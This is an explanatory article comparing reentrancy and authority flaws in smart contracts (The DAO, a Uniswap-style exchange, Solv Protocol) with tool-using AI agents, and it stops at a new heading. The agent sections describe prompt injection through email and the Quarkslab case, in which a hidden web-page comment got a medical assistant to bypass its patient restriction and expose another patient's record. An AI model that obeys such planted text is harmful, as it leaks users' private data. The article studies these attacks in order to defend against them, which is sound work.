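# What smart contract exploits teach about combining authority in AI agent systems

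## What do smart contracts and AI agents have in common?

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. The program holds assets, and anyone can call it, including other contracts. An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions by calling tools, such as programs that search a database, send mail or make a payment. The two technologies work very differently, but both combine programs that different people wrote at different times. These programs act for one another, and each has some power of its own over money, files or accounts. Together they can do something that none of their authors meant to allow. Smart contracts have a much longer public record of such failures than agents do, going back to 2016, when an attacker drained The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a contract.

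### How smart contracts work

Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for smart contracts, has accounts that people control and accounts that code controls. A person controls an account with a private key, a secret number used to sign transactions. A contract's account has an address, code and storage but no key, and its code runs whenever a person or another contract calls it. Every transaction starts with a key holder's signature. If the transaction calls a contract, that contract may call a second, and the second a third, all inside the same transaction. Decentralized finance (DeFi), the lending, trading and other financial services that run on contracts, consists largely of such chains of calls.

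In an ordinary call, the blockchain gives the called contract the address of its immediate caller, which the caller cannot fake. If Alice calls an exchange contract and the exchange calls another contract, that contract receives the exchange's address, not Alice's. It can also look up who signed the original transaction, but granting access on that basis is easy to abuse, because any contract Alice calls could then impersonate her. Contracts therefore generally check the immediate caller, so the exchange acts with its own permissions no matter who called it.

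In the simplest case, a token is a row in a contract's table. The token contract records that one address owns 50 units and another owns 200, and a transfer subtracts from one row and adds to the other. Owners can move their own units or record an approval, which lets another address spend those units up to a limit.

Transactions are atomic, meaning that either all the steps take effect or the blockchain undoes all of them. If Alice's exchange takes her 100 units of one token and then fails to deliver the other token, she gets the 100 units back and loses only the fee for running the code. (A contract may also catch the failure of another contract that it called and carry on, in which case the blockchain undoes only the failed call.) A theft that runs to its last step without a fault counts as a successful transaction, so the blockchain does not undo it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*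 (Algithami, 2026), a survey of how agents and blockchains connect, stresses that nobody can reverse an error once the chain has committed it.

### What the loss figures cover

Faulty contracts do not account for all crypto losses. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that CertiK, a blockchain security firm, counted $268.2 million in losses across 63 incidents in November 2026. Eleven wallet compromises, in which the weak point was broadly the system that authorizes transfers, made up $207.6 million of that, or 77%. The 34 incidents in the firm's "exploit" category came to only $21.5 million, about the same as the $22.1 million lost in six thefts of private keys.

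The largest entry in these figures, $133 million, is a theft from the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa. According to TechRadar's *French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa hit in cyberattack*, the attackers took the money from the bank itself and reportedly converted it into cryptocurrency afterwards. CertiK's categories other than wallet compromise add up to $60.6 million, so the wallet total must include the bank theft. Without it, ten wallet compromises account for $74.6 million of the remaining $135.2 million, or 55% rather than 77%.

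The "exploit" label is imprecise too. On October 29, 2026, a thief took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest crypto exchange. CertiK's *Security Dashboard* (2026) shows $6.41 billion of "exploit" losses for October and only $150.8 million in the next-largest category, so the Binance theft must be among the exploits. Yet neither of Binance's two explanations involves a flaw in a smart contract. The first, reported in *The $6.3 billion Binance hack* (Roberts, 2026), was a compromised developer laptop. The later one, reported in EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), describes a tampered software download, a fake recruitment process and internal AI tools that helped the attackers reach wallet engineers' devices.

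Flaws in contract logic are therefore only part of the record, and probably a small part by value in the autumn of 2026. A single month is also a poor sample, since CertiK's adjusted losses, which exclude frozen or returned money, ranged from $48.7 million in February 2026 to $3.72 billion in October. Contract failures are worth studying mainly because investigators can often establish what caused them. The blockchain publicly records the transactions and the code that ran, whereas the public learns about an intrusion into a company's laptops mostly from the company's own statements.

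Wallet breaches also raise the question of how much authority one process should have, which matters for agents too. Rivas imagines a $20 million treasury whose everyday signing process can move the whole balance. If its managers limit that process to $1 million and require independent approval to move the rest, a breach is just as likely but costs far less.

### How agents call tools and other agents

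A language model without tools only produces text. It can suggest a list of steps, but a person has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Tool calls let software carry out those steps. The application around the model, known as the host, gives it descriptions of the available tools. The model writes a structured request to use one of them, the host executes the request and returns the result, and the model uses that result to pick its next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, defines a tool call broadly as any request through a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, transmit or act on information.

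Many of these calls now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. The late-2025 version, Model Context Protocol (2025), distinguishes between hosts, clients (connectors inside the host) and servers (services that offer tools). Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, uses a weather service as an example. The client requests a list of tools, and the server returns a tool's name, a description in ordinary English and a formal list of accepted inputs. The model selects the tool and fills in "New York", the client sends the call, and the server returns a line of text about the temperature and clouds. The model reads that line along with the rest of its context.

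The specification contains warnings suited to systems whose parts are built by people who don't know each other. A server may attach annotations about how its tools behave, but clients must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Two servers may each offer a tool called "search", so a client that combines them needs a way to tell the tools apart. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and it leaves the design of the user's controls to application developers.

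Adoption of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has been fast. The release announcement for the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month for the main software kits. That figure includes automated installations, so it measures traffic more than users. Surapani and colleagues cite a separate count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions rather than only look up information.

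Agents also hand work to other agents. A lead agent, or orchestrator, may split a task among sub-agents, which can have their own instructions, memories and credentials. Surapani and colleagues describe five layers: the human user, the organization that deploys the agent, the orchestrator, the sub-agents, and the tools. Legitimate authority starts with the user and should shrink or stay the same at each layer below. In practice, authority often doesn't follow a simple chain, because agents can branch, merge and call one another as peers.

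Prompt injection enters at the far end of the chain. An email inbox is a tool that the agent is allowed to read, but strangers can send messages to it. If the agent treats text in a message as an instruction, the stranger who wrote it gains some use of the user's authority. Surapani and colleagues argue that this is a failure of authorization as well as a weakness in the model. That seems right, and it means a system can check whether an action is permitted even when nobody can be sure why the model proposed it.

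### Hardy's confused deputy

Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, a problem much older than language models or blockchains. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, an operating system designer. Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

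Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions, in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics for the company on how people used the programming language, and it wrote these to a file in SYSX. So the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory, including the billing records.

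A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The compiler requested that the operating system open the file, and the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a license for SYSX. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

Hardy then considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse names in other people's directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the directory did not exist under that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some customers might have legitimate access to files in it. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler each time a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the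 staff added the license, and to notice the problem they would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the license from Tymshare, but could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between them. Soon some applications needed more than two sources of authority, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files.

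The story also shows how permission differs from authority. Permission covers what the rules let a party do directly, while authority also covers what the party can bring about through others that act for it. The customer had the authority to destroy the billing file through the compiler, even though the customer had no permission to write to that file and an audit of the customer's permissions would have found nothing wrong.

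### Access lists and capabilities

Tymshare's system decided access by identity, checking which program was asking and what its rules allowed that program to open. An access list works the same way. It records who may use a resource, and the requester supplies only the resource's name. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, so it would need no rule about SYSX, and the customer would hand over another capability for the debugging output. A customer who had no capability for the billing file could not pass one on, and the file's name alone would not grant access.

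*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) later proved in a formal model that capabilities and access lists are fundamentally different. Still, capabilities have never been generally accepted. A sympathetic introduction in Habitat Chronicles (2017) describes the idea as controversial, partly because of academic tribalism and partly because of engineers' often healthy wariness of novelty. Hardy himself warned that systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes ended up with the disadvantages of both.

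Contracts and agents both tend to use access lists. A token contract checks the caller's address against its table, but the private key behind that address works more like a bearer instrument, since whoever has the key controls the account. MCP has a similar mixture. When a server needs to keep track of something between calls, such as a shopping basket, it can return an identifier for the model to include in later calls. If the server can tell who is calling, the specification calls this identifier "a name, not a capability" and advises the server to check the caller's rights every time. Otherwise, the server can only check that the caller has the identifier, so the identifier should be hard to guess and should expire.

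A demonstration by the security firm Quarkslab closely resembles Hardy's case. The firm built a medical assistant with a tool that returned a patient's history for any patient number. A logged-in patient could give the assistant another patient's number and get that patient's record. Adding an instruction that limited the assistant to the current patient stopped the direct request, but a hidden comment in a web page given to the assistant got around it. Changing the tool fixed the problem, either by making it compare the number with the logged-in user or by no longer letting the model supply a number. This was a home-made application on a small model from early 2024, so it is weak evidence of how often current agents fall for such text. But the flaw in the tool did not depend on the model, because the first request succeeded without any trickery.

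### The shared problem and three differences

A DeFi contract and an agent with tools are both in the compiler's position. The author of each did not know all the programs that would later call it or answer its calls. Each uses its own authority on behalf of others and has to act on requests and replies from parties its author had no reason to trust. A check that was enough for one program on its own may not be enough once another program can reach it, as happened when the compiler got its license.

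Smart contracts and AI agents differ in three main ways: contracts run fixed code, agents interpret natural language, and a blockchain can undo a transaction as a whole. Given the same starting state and inputs, a contract always does the same thing, so an analyst can replay an attack exactly. Algithami contrasts this with language models, whose output may vary between runs on identical input. A flaw in an agent may therefore appear on some attempts and not others, and the evidence for it is usually a success rate.

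Agents take instructions in natural language, which adds ways for them to fail. A contract call has a fixed position for an amount, and the contract treats whatever is there as an amount, whoever supplied it. An agent receives the user's instructions, the tool descriptions and the contents of a stranger's email all as text, and the model has to work out which parts are instructions to follow. Contract code has no close equivalent to this problem, so lessons from contracts are likely to be weakest here.

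An agent's task normally has no counterpart to the atomic transaction. If the fourth tool call fails, the first three remain in effect unless someone has built a way to reverse them. Algithami's comparison of blockchains with ordinary web services lists the web services as reversible, but its example is a weather lookup. That label overstates how easily an agent's actions can be reversed when it sends email or pays invoices. A recipient may have read the email before the next step fails, and nothing in MCP's tool calls will cancel it.

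## How can a contract be called again before it has finished?

When an Ethereum contract calls another contract, it pauses until that call returns. During the pause, the second contract can call the first one back, directly or through other contracts, and this new call can finish before the original one resumes. This is called reentrancy, and it is dangerous when the original call has updated only some of the contract's records, because the new call then relies on records that are temporarily wrong.

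### Paying first and updating afterwards

In June 2016 Peter Vessenes, founder of the Blockchain Foundation, published a short withdrawal function and invited his readers to find the problem. The function looks up how much the contract owes the caller, sends the caller that amount of ether (Ethereum's currency), and then sets the caller's recorded balance to zero.

The middle step causes the problem because paying a contract also calls it. When ether arrives, the receiving contract runs its fallback function, which can contain any instructions the contract's author chooses, including a call back to the withdrawal function. In *Smart Contract Security*, Reitwiessner (2016) warned developers that they cannot prevent the recipient's code from running when they send ether.

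Suppose a contract holds 100 ether for ten depositors, each with a recorded balance of 10. Between operations, the program relies on the recorded balances adding up to the ether held, a condition called an invariant. Now one depositor, itself a contract, withdraws its 10 ether. The contract sends the payment before updating its records, so it holds 90 ether while the recorded balances still add up to 100. If the depositor's code calls the withdrawal function again at this point, the function finds a balance of 10 and pays another 10. Every further nested call does the same. When the depositor stops, the pending calls finish one by one and each sets the depositor's balance to zero, but this doesn't restore the ether taken from the other nine. The transaction isn't reversed, because no step failed.

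Even an ordinary withdrawal briefly breaks the invariant, which is hard to avoid because a program changes one thing at a time. The damage comes from letting somebody else's code run while the records still show money that has gone. If the function had set the balance to zero before paying, the nested call would have paid out nothing.

What the recipient can do also depends on gas, the metered computation that the sender of a transaction pays for. One of Reitwiessner's examples was an auction contract that paid a refund before clearing the record. It was safe only because the standard "send" command in Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, gives the recipient too little gas to trigger another payment. The same design was open to attack if it used Solidity's more general "call" command, which passes on all the available gas by default. Reitwiessner published this on June 10,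 2016, a week before an attacker used the pattern against The DAO.

### The DAO

Members of The DAO, which had no fund managers, bought tokens with ether and voted on which projects to finance. CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016) reported 23,000 voting members and about $162 million in ether. The software came from the company Slock.it.

The fund had critics before anyone mentioned reentrancy. Hacking Distributed's *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO* (2016), published on May 27, described other flaws in the design, such as a way for one investor to trap another's money. CoinDesk traced how the reentrancy warning spread in the second week of June. A GitHub user, chriseth, mentioned the problem in passing, and Vessenes wrote it up. Developers at Maker DAO, another Ethereum project, then tested the attack successfully on their own contract.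 A member of The DAO's forum, eththrowa, confirmed that The DAO's code for paying out rewards had the same weakness. A day later, Slock.it's founder, Stephan Tual, posted a link to a fix and announced that no DAO funds were at risk. The fix still needed the members' agreement, and the attack began on June 17.

The attacker used the function by which members left the fund. Members could not simply withdraw their ether. As Hacking Distributed, in *Thoughts on The DAO Hack*, described it that day, a departing member had to create a "child DAO", a new fund running the same code, move a share of the ether into it and leave it there for 27 days. Daian (2016), in *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, went through this split function line by line. It worked out the member's share roughly as follows:

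ether to move = member's recorded tokens × ether in the fund ÷ all tokens

The contract fixed the last two figures once for each split proposal. The split function then moved the ether to the child DAO, paid the member any reward due, and only after that set the member's token balance to zero. The reward payment handed control to the attacker's contract, which called the split function again. Because the token balance had not changed and the other figures were fixed, each nested call moved the same amount of ether.

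According to Daian, nesting alone would have multiplied the attacker's share by only about thirty, because Ethereum limits how deeply calls can nest. The split function also set the attacker's balance to zero at the end, which should have prevented a repeat. But before it reached that step, the attacker's contract used The DAO's ordinary transfer function to move the tokens to another account. The split then zeroed an account that was already empty, and the attacker moved the tokens back and started again.

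Slock.it's announced fix would not have stopped this. It changed the reward function to record a reward before paying it. In a nested call, the reward would then have been zero, but the contract would still have sent a payment of zero, and even an empty payment runs the recipient's code. That code could call the split function again before the split function had updated its own records. Daian suspected that reviewers had missed this because they tend to check one function at a time and assume that a call to a safe function is safe. The new reward function was safe on its own, and the split function would have been safe without the reward payment.

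Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, announced the attack in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016) while it was still going on. He described it as a recursive call that collected ether "many times over in a single transaction". He stressed that the fault was in The DAO and not in Ethereum, and advised developers not to put more than about $10 million into one contract until they had more experience. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether. According to WithSecure Labs (2016), this was worth about $53 million and was a third of the fund.

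BitMEX's *Revisiting "The DAO"* records that from June 21 a group of friendly hackers used the same flaw to rescue the remaining ether, moving about 8.1 million into child DAOs of their own. Everyone then had to wait out the holding period, which gave the community time to decide on a response. Buterin's notice had proposed a limited software change that would freeze the attacker's ether without reversing any transaction. In July the community went further and adopted a hard fork, a change of rules that splits the network unless everybody adopts it. Under the plan in the Ethereum Foundation's *To Fork or Not to Fork* (2016), the new software would move the ether from a list of accounts into a recovery contract, where members could exchange 100 DAO tokens for one ether. The fork took place at block 1,920,000 on July 20. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that it had moved about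 12 million ether, including both the attacker's and the rescuers', and that roughly 85% of miners, who add blocks to the chain, were on the new version.

A minority kept the old chain running under the name Ethereum Classic, with the theft intact. In September 2016, Fortune (2016) valued all of that chain's currency at $119 million and, citing Bitcoin Magazine, reported that the thief still held about 5% of it. The network reversed a committed theft, but only by agreement among the people who ran it, and the reversal left a lasting split. They had time to act only because The DAO's own rules locked up the stolen ether.

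People disagreed about whether Solidity was at fault. Before the attack, Taylor Gerring of the Ethereum Foundation told CoinDesk that a programmer could make this mistake but that it was not inherent in the language. After the attack, Hacking Distributed argued that the language was to blame because it let a call that looked ordinary turn into a recursive one. It added that Solidity's own designer had reviewed Slock.it's code, and that if he could not make it secure, nobody could. The same post questioned whether the event counted as a hack at all, since nobody had written down what The DAO was supposed to do. Two days after the attack, Buterin (2016) wrote in *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* that a theft from a contract is by definition a gap between what the code does and what its developers intended, and that intentions are hard to state in full. The invariant in the withdrawal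 example was an intention that appeared nowhere in the code.

### An exchange that was open to attack through its tokens

In that post Buterin also described a harder case. An exchange that accepts any token has to call token contracts written by strangers and give them enough gas to do their work, and one of them might call back into the exchange. In January 2019 an audit found this kind of weakness in Uniswap, an exchange on Ethereum. Cecchetti, Yao and colleagues reduced it to a small example in *Compositional Security for Reentrant Applications*.

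The exchange holds a pool of two tokens, X and Y. It sets its price so that the number of X times the number of Y stays the same. This product is its invariant. The pool starts with 6 of each, so the invariant is 36. If a trader sells 6 X, the pool has 12 X and must keep 36 ÷ 12 = 3 Y, so the exchange pays out the other 3. If the trader then sells another 6 X, the pool has 18 X and must keep 36 ÷ 18 = 2 Y, so the exchange pays out 1. In total, the trader receives 4 Y for 12 X.

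Now suppose that the token contract for X notifies the sender whenever it makes a transfer, and that the trader uses this notice to start another sale before the first is complete. The steps are:

- The exchange reads its balances, 6 and 6, and calculates that it owes the trader 3 Y.
- It asks the X contract to collect 6 X. The X contract updates its table, so the pool now has 12 X, and then notifies the trader.
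- The trader's code calls the exchange and sells another 6 X. The exchange reads 12 X and 6 Y, because the 3 Y it owes have not left yet. The product appears to be 72, so it keeps 72 ÷ 18 = 4 Y and pays out 2.
- The inner sale ends. The outer sale continues from where it stopped and pays the 3 Y calculated at the start.

| Order of sales | Moment | X in pool | Y in pool | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
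| Either | Start | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| One after the other | 3 Y paid | 12 | 3 | 36 |
| One after the other | 1 Y paid | 18 | 2 | 36 |
| Nested | Inner sale begins | 12 | 6 | 72 |
| Nested | Inner sale pays 2 Y | 18 | 4 | 72 |
| Nested | Outer sale pays 3 Y | 18 | 1 | 18 |

The trader has 5 Y instead of 4, and the pool has 18 X and 1 Y. The trader gains more than the one extra Y, because the pool now prices Y far too high. The pool's product is now 18, so the trader can buy back all 12 X for 2 Y, which leaves the pool with 6 X and 3 Y and the trader with a profit of 3 Y. After two honest sales, buying back the 12 X would cost all 4 Y, and the trader would end up where they started.

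Cecchetti and colleagues stress that each contract followed the best practice of the time, which was to finish changing your own records before calling anyone else. The token contract updated its table before it notified the trader. The exchange in the example relied on balances in the two token contracts' tables and had none of its own to update. Those balances were correct again only after both transfers. The exchange's author had assumed that a transfer would only move tokens and return, but the interface between the contracts could not express that assumption, so tokens that violated it could still trade on the exchange.

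Real tokens could be worse than the one in the example. *Latent Bugs in Billion-plus Dollar Code*, by the security firm Dedaub, points out that the ERC-777 standard requires a token contract to notify the sender before it updates the balances. In the example, the inner sale would then also read balances of 6 X and 6 Y and pay out 3 Y, leaving the pool with no Y. Dedaub found the same dependence on the token in about fifteen lines of reward-scheme code that developers had copied into 239 Ethereum contracts. The code issued shares to a depositor and then collected the deposit, so it called the token contract last, as the rule required. With an ERC-777 token, a depositor could have called back after receiving the shares but before paying, when the contract would have priced shares too low. The 13 contracts that held money, the largest with $960 million, were safe because none of them happened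 to use such a token.

In April 2020 the weakness led to a theft of $25 million, more than a year after the audit exposed it. Cecchetti and colleagues treat Uniswap and the lending service Lendf.Me as one case because both were open to the same kind of callback, but the $25 million came from Lendf.Me, according to Chainscore Labs.

### Two definitions of reentrancy

In both The DAO and the Uniswap example, contract A calls contract B, and B calls A before the first call has finished. Most analysis tools look for this pattern. OWASP's *SC08:2026 Reentrancy Attacks* (2026), an entry in a widely used list of contract weaknesses, still defines reentrancy as a call back into the original contract. Cecchetti and colleagues call this pattern "object reentrancy" and argue that the contract is the wrong boundary for defining reentrancy. A contract is a unit of code, and a programmer can divide the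 same application into one contract or several.

One definition of reentrancy is based on trust. Each operation has an integrity level, which reflects how far the system trusts the code and data that influence it. An execution is reentrant at a given level if code trusted at that level calls less trusted code, which then calls trusted code again, either directly or through other code. The two pieces of trusted code can be in different contracts.

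The definitions disagree in two kinds of case. One is an application split across contracts that trust each other. Contract A calls an outsider, which then calls contract C in the same application. Nobody has called A twice, so there is no object reentrancy, but the outsider has entered the application before it finished its work. Cecchetti and colleagues give the Parity Wallet, an Ethereum wallet, as an example of such a split, which they link to two well-known attacks.

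In the opposite case, only some of a contract's operations are trusted. Their example is Town Crier, a service that fetches outside data, such as a stock price, and delivers it by calling the customer contract that requested it. During a delivery, the customer might call back to change where Town Crier should send the answer to a request. The object definition counts this as reentrancy, but the call affects only data that the customer already controls, so it cannot damage anything the service relies on.

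Some reentrancy is harmless even under the trust definition. A Town Crier customer that has requested the same price from several sources may cancel the remaining requests once it has enough answers. It does so by calling a trusted function while it is still receiving a delivery. This is safe because Town Crier marks a request as closed before it calls the customer, so nobody can collect a refund for a request that Town Crier is already answering. A ban on all reentrancy would prevent this. Buterin considered such a ban in 2016 and expected it to create new surprises.

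Cecchetti and colleagues also define reentrancy as secure when every property of a program's trusted data that holds in all runs without reentrancy also holds in the runs with it. Programmers can ignore reentrancy when they check code that meets this definition. The exchange doesn't meet it, because the product stays at 36 through any series of separate sales but falls to 18 when one sale runs inside another.

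The trust definition fits the cases better, but someone has to specify how far each operation is trusted, which ordinary contract code doesn't do. A tool can apply the object definition to any existing contract, which probably helps explain why that definition is still in use.

### A key-value store with the same flaw

The trust definition is not specific to money or blockchains. Cecchetti and colleagues illustrate this with a key-value store, a common component that keeps values under names for programs to look up. Many such stores let the caller supply a function to compute a missing value. The store finds the position where the value belongs, runs the caller's function, and writes the result at that position.

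A malicious function can call the store's own "clear" operation before it returns a result. The store then replaces its array, the block of memory that holds the values, with a new, empty one. When the function returns, the store writes the result at the position it found earlier, which may be far beyond the end of the new array. Languages such as C don't check for this, so the result ends up in an unrelated part of memory, which can let an attacker run code on the machine. Java's documentation recommends that developers test whether the function has changed the store and stop with an error if it has, even though Java checks for writes beyond the end of an array.

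The position the store looked up was correct at the time, but it had become wrong by the time the store used it. Similar errors occur when two processes change the same data at once, but here there is only one process. A lock that keeps other threads out does not help, because the interfering call comes from the same thread. Cecchetti and colleagues also cite critical vulnerabilities in Internet Explorer with this cause, and expect the problem wherever a service must accept new requests while waiting for another service to respond.

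### Solv Protocol

Contracts were still losing money this way in 2026. On March 5, an attacker took about $2.7 million from a vault run by Solv Protocol, a DeFi project. According to The Block's *Solv Protocol says exploit drained $2.7 million from Bitcoin yield vault* (2026), Solv said it had lost 38.0474 SolvBTC, its bitcoin-backed token, and that fewer than ten users of a single vault were affected. It said it would cover the loss and offered the attacker 10% as a reward for returning the money. Rekt's *SOLV* (2026) reported that the contract had gone into use without an audit.

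The vault issued BRO tokens to users who deposited a share in the form of an NFT, a one-of-a-kind token. The NFT followed the ERC-3525 standard, which extends the older ERC-721. Behnke (2026), in *Explained: The Solv Hack*, traced the flaw to this inheritance. In a "safe" transfer, ERC-721 requires the token contract to call the recipient, which here was the vault. QuillAudits' *Solv Protocol $2.5M Exploit* (2026) sets out the order of events. The vault's mint function, which issues new tokens, requested the NFT transfer. The transfer triggered the vault's receiving function, which issued BRO tokens for the deposit. Control then returned to the mint function, which issued the same amount again.

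The attacker could exchange BRO tokens for the NFT share and deposit it again, which doubled the holding each time. Doubling 135 tokens 22 times gives about 566 million, close to the 567 million that the security firms reported. The attacker sold 165 million for the 38 SolvBTC, about 99% of the vault's reserves according to Hypernative (2026), a monitoring firm that detected the attack. Later that month, BlockSec reported another theft through a callback, from a contract that recorded new deposits before the payment for them had settled.

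The firms disagree about whether the Solv theft was reentrancy. Behnke calls it a classic case. Verichains' *Solv Protocol Hack Analysis* says it was not, because control never left the vault and the vault made no external calls. That is hard to reconcile with QuillAudits' account, in which transferring the NFT triggers a call back to the vault. By that account, the theft was reentrancy under the object definition. Whether it was also reentrancy under the trust definition depends on the NFT contract. If there was good reason to trust that contract as much as the vault itself, no less trusted code ran in between, and the flaw was simply that the vault counted the same deposit twice.

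Verichains still has an important point, because the DAO's attacker had to place their own code in the gap, whereas here, according to QuillAudits, any deposit of this kind would have produced twice as many tokens as it should have, so a test with one honest deposit could have revealed the flaw.

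## Which defences against reentrancy have held?

Ethereum developers still rely on two defences against reentrancy: updating a contract's records before calling another contract, and locking the contract while it runs. A third defence gave the recipient of a payment too little gas to do any harm. It became unreliable when Ethereum changed its gas prices, and Solidity's developers are now removing it from the language. Queued messages need a different platform, and a type system called SeRIF needs a different programming language. Each of these five defences depends on an assumption that can fail.

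### Updating records before calling out

Solidity's *Security Considerations*, part of the language's official documentation, recommends a pattern called checks-effects-interactions. A function first checks the request, then makes every change to its own contract's records, and only then calls other contracts. In the withdrawal example, the function would set the depositor's balance to zero before paying.

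Cecchetti and colleagues explain why this works. If a function updates its records and finishes all its other work before making the outside call, a call back into the contract has the same effect as a second call made after the first one returned. They call this harmless form "tail reentrancy".

The documentation describes the pattern as "foolproof", but adds that a called contract could change a third contract on which the first depends. The Uniswap exchange had this problem because it relied on balances stored in the token contracts. The pattern also cannot help a function that needs an answer from another contract before it can continue. The team behind Vyper, another Ethereum language, says such functions are common in DeFi.

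A function that calls two outsiders cannot call both of them last. An example of this comes from Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, a doctoral thesis on how separately written programs can cooperate without damaging one another. Sills (2019), in *Preventing Reentrancy Attacks in Smart Contracts*, retold it for Agoric, a smart contract company where Miller also worked. A bank account holds $4,000, and it notifies two other programs, called listeners, whenever its balance changes. One is a finance application that deposits $1,000 if the balance falls below $4,000. The other displays the balance on a web page. The owner then withdraws $100:

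1. The account records a balance of $3,900 and notifies the finance application, which deposits $1,000.
2. The account records $4,900 and starts a second round of notices, although the web page has not yet received its notice from the first round.
3. The finance application receives the new figure and does nothing. The web page receives it and displays $4,900.
4. The second round is over, so the account resumes the first. It sends the web page the notice that was still outstanding, and the page displays $3,900.

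The account holds $4,900 but the page shows $3,900, even though the account updated its balance before every notice and nobody attacked it. The function still had to notify the web page after it notified the finance application, and by then the deposit had made the balance it sent out of date. If the web page had been first on the list of listeners, it would have ended with the right balance, so a test could easily miss the fault.

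Updating a contract's records before it calls other contracts protects those records, but it does not ensure that everyone the contract notifies ends up with the same information. A wrong number on a web page does little damage, although a program that made payments based on it could do a lot more.

### Limiting the recipient's gas

Solidity's "send" and "transfer" commands pay ether and give the recipient a fixed 2,300 gas to run its code. For years this was enough to log an event but not to change stored data, which required at least 5,000 gas. A recipient could therefore do no harm even if the paying contract updated its records late. The limit never protected other kinds of call, since a token contract needs more than 2,300 gas to run. The protection also depended on how much gas each operation required, which Ethereum's developers could change.

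Ethereum's developers planned such a change for January 16, 2019, as part of the Constantinople upgrade (Jameson, 2019, *Ethereum Constantinople Upgrade Announcement*). It would have cut the gas needed to change a storage location again within the same transaction from 5,000 to 200. On January 15, the security firm ChainSecurity warned in *Constantinople enables new Reentrancy Attack* (2019) that a recipient would then be able to change stored data with its 2,300 gas. Its example was a contract that divided money between two people and looked up their shares separately for each payment. The first recipient could alter the shares before the second payment. The contract was safe under the old gas rules and would have become unsafe without any change to its code.

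ChainSecurity scanned Ethereum and found no vulnerable contracts, but the scan left out complex contracts that nobody had decompiled. Ethereum's developers had about 37 hours to decide whether to postpone the Constantinople upgrade, according to *Core devs discussion about a vulnerability in Constantinople, delay of the upgrade*. One of them, Martin Holst Swende, found the example "a bit contrived" and wanted to know whether a more common pattern had the same weakness. Nobody had found an affected contract in use, but the developers postponed the upgrade because ruling out the risk would have taken longer than the time left, according to Infura's *Security Alert Ethereum Constantinople Postponement*, a joint statement by several organisations.

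One response, the Ethereum improvement proposal *EIP-1706*, suggested turning the assumption into a rule by having Ethereum refuse to change stored data when a call has little gas left. The Istanbul upgrade adopted this idea later in 2019. According to ChainSecurity, a storage write fails if 2,300 gas or less remains, whatever the write costs.

Istanbul also increased the gas needed to read stored data, so an honest recipient whose code had just fitted within 2,300 gas could now run out and be unable to accept a payment. Changes to gas charges could therefore make the limit either unsafe or unusable. Consensys Diligence's *Stop Using Solidity's transfer() Now* (2019) advised developers in September to abandon the two commands. OpenZeppelin (2019), which publishes a widely used library of contract code, gave the same advice in November.

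The assumption failed again with transient storage, which Ethereum clears after every transaction. ChainSecurity's *TSTORE Low Gas Reentrancy* (2023) pointed out that writing to it would cost only 100 gas and that the Istanbul rule did not apply. Recipients could once more change data during a low-gas payment, but only in contracts that used transient storage.

In December 2025 the Solidity compiler began warning programmers who use "send" or "transfer", both of which version 0.9.0 is due to remove (Solidity, 2025). The replacement passes on all available gas by default, so programmers have to protect their contracts by updating state before sending the payment or by using a lock. Solidity's developers say the compiler cannot offer a simple payment that will stay safe. That would need a new Ethereum instruction, such as the proposed PAY, which would move ether without running the recipient's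 code.

### Locks

A reentrancy lock is a flag that a contract stores. A locked function checks that the flag is off, turns it on, does its work and turns it off again. Any call to a locked function while the flag is on fails. Unlike ordering, a lock works when a function has to wait for the result of an external call. A lock on the Uniswap exchange would have stopped the nested sale whatever the token contract did.

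A reentrancy lock has to cover every function that uses the same records, even if the functions are in different contracts. Consensys Diligence warns that protecting a single function is not enough, because an attacker can enter through another. The DAO's attacker did this by calling the ordinary transfer function while the split function was still running.

In read-only reentrancy, one contract requests a figure from another halfway through an operation, when the figure is wrong, and acts on it. Functions that only report figures are easy to overlook because they change nothing. *Temporarily Restricting Solidity Smart Contract Interactions* (2024) uses this attack to show why developers should restrict whole sets of functions together. It also describes stricter rules, such as blocking a second call to a function in the same transaction, even after the first call has finished.

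Locks also stop harmless calls. In *Concurrency Among Strangers* (2005), Miller, Tribble and Shapiro argued that it is hard to use locks to stop programs from interfering with one another without also stopping them from cooperating. Sills adds that locks can cause deadlock, in which programs wait for one another forever. That objection is weaker on Ethereum, where a call to a locked contract fails at once instead of waiting, but the failure can still undo a legitimate transaction.

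Turning a flag on and off in ordinary storage also costs gas. Transient storage, which undermined the gas limit for a second time, made locks more practical by reducing this cost.

### The Vyper compiler fault

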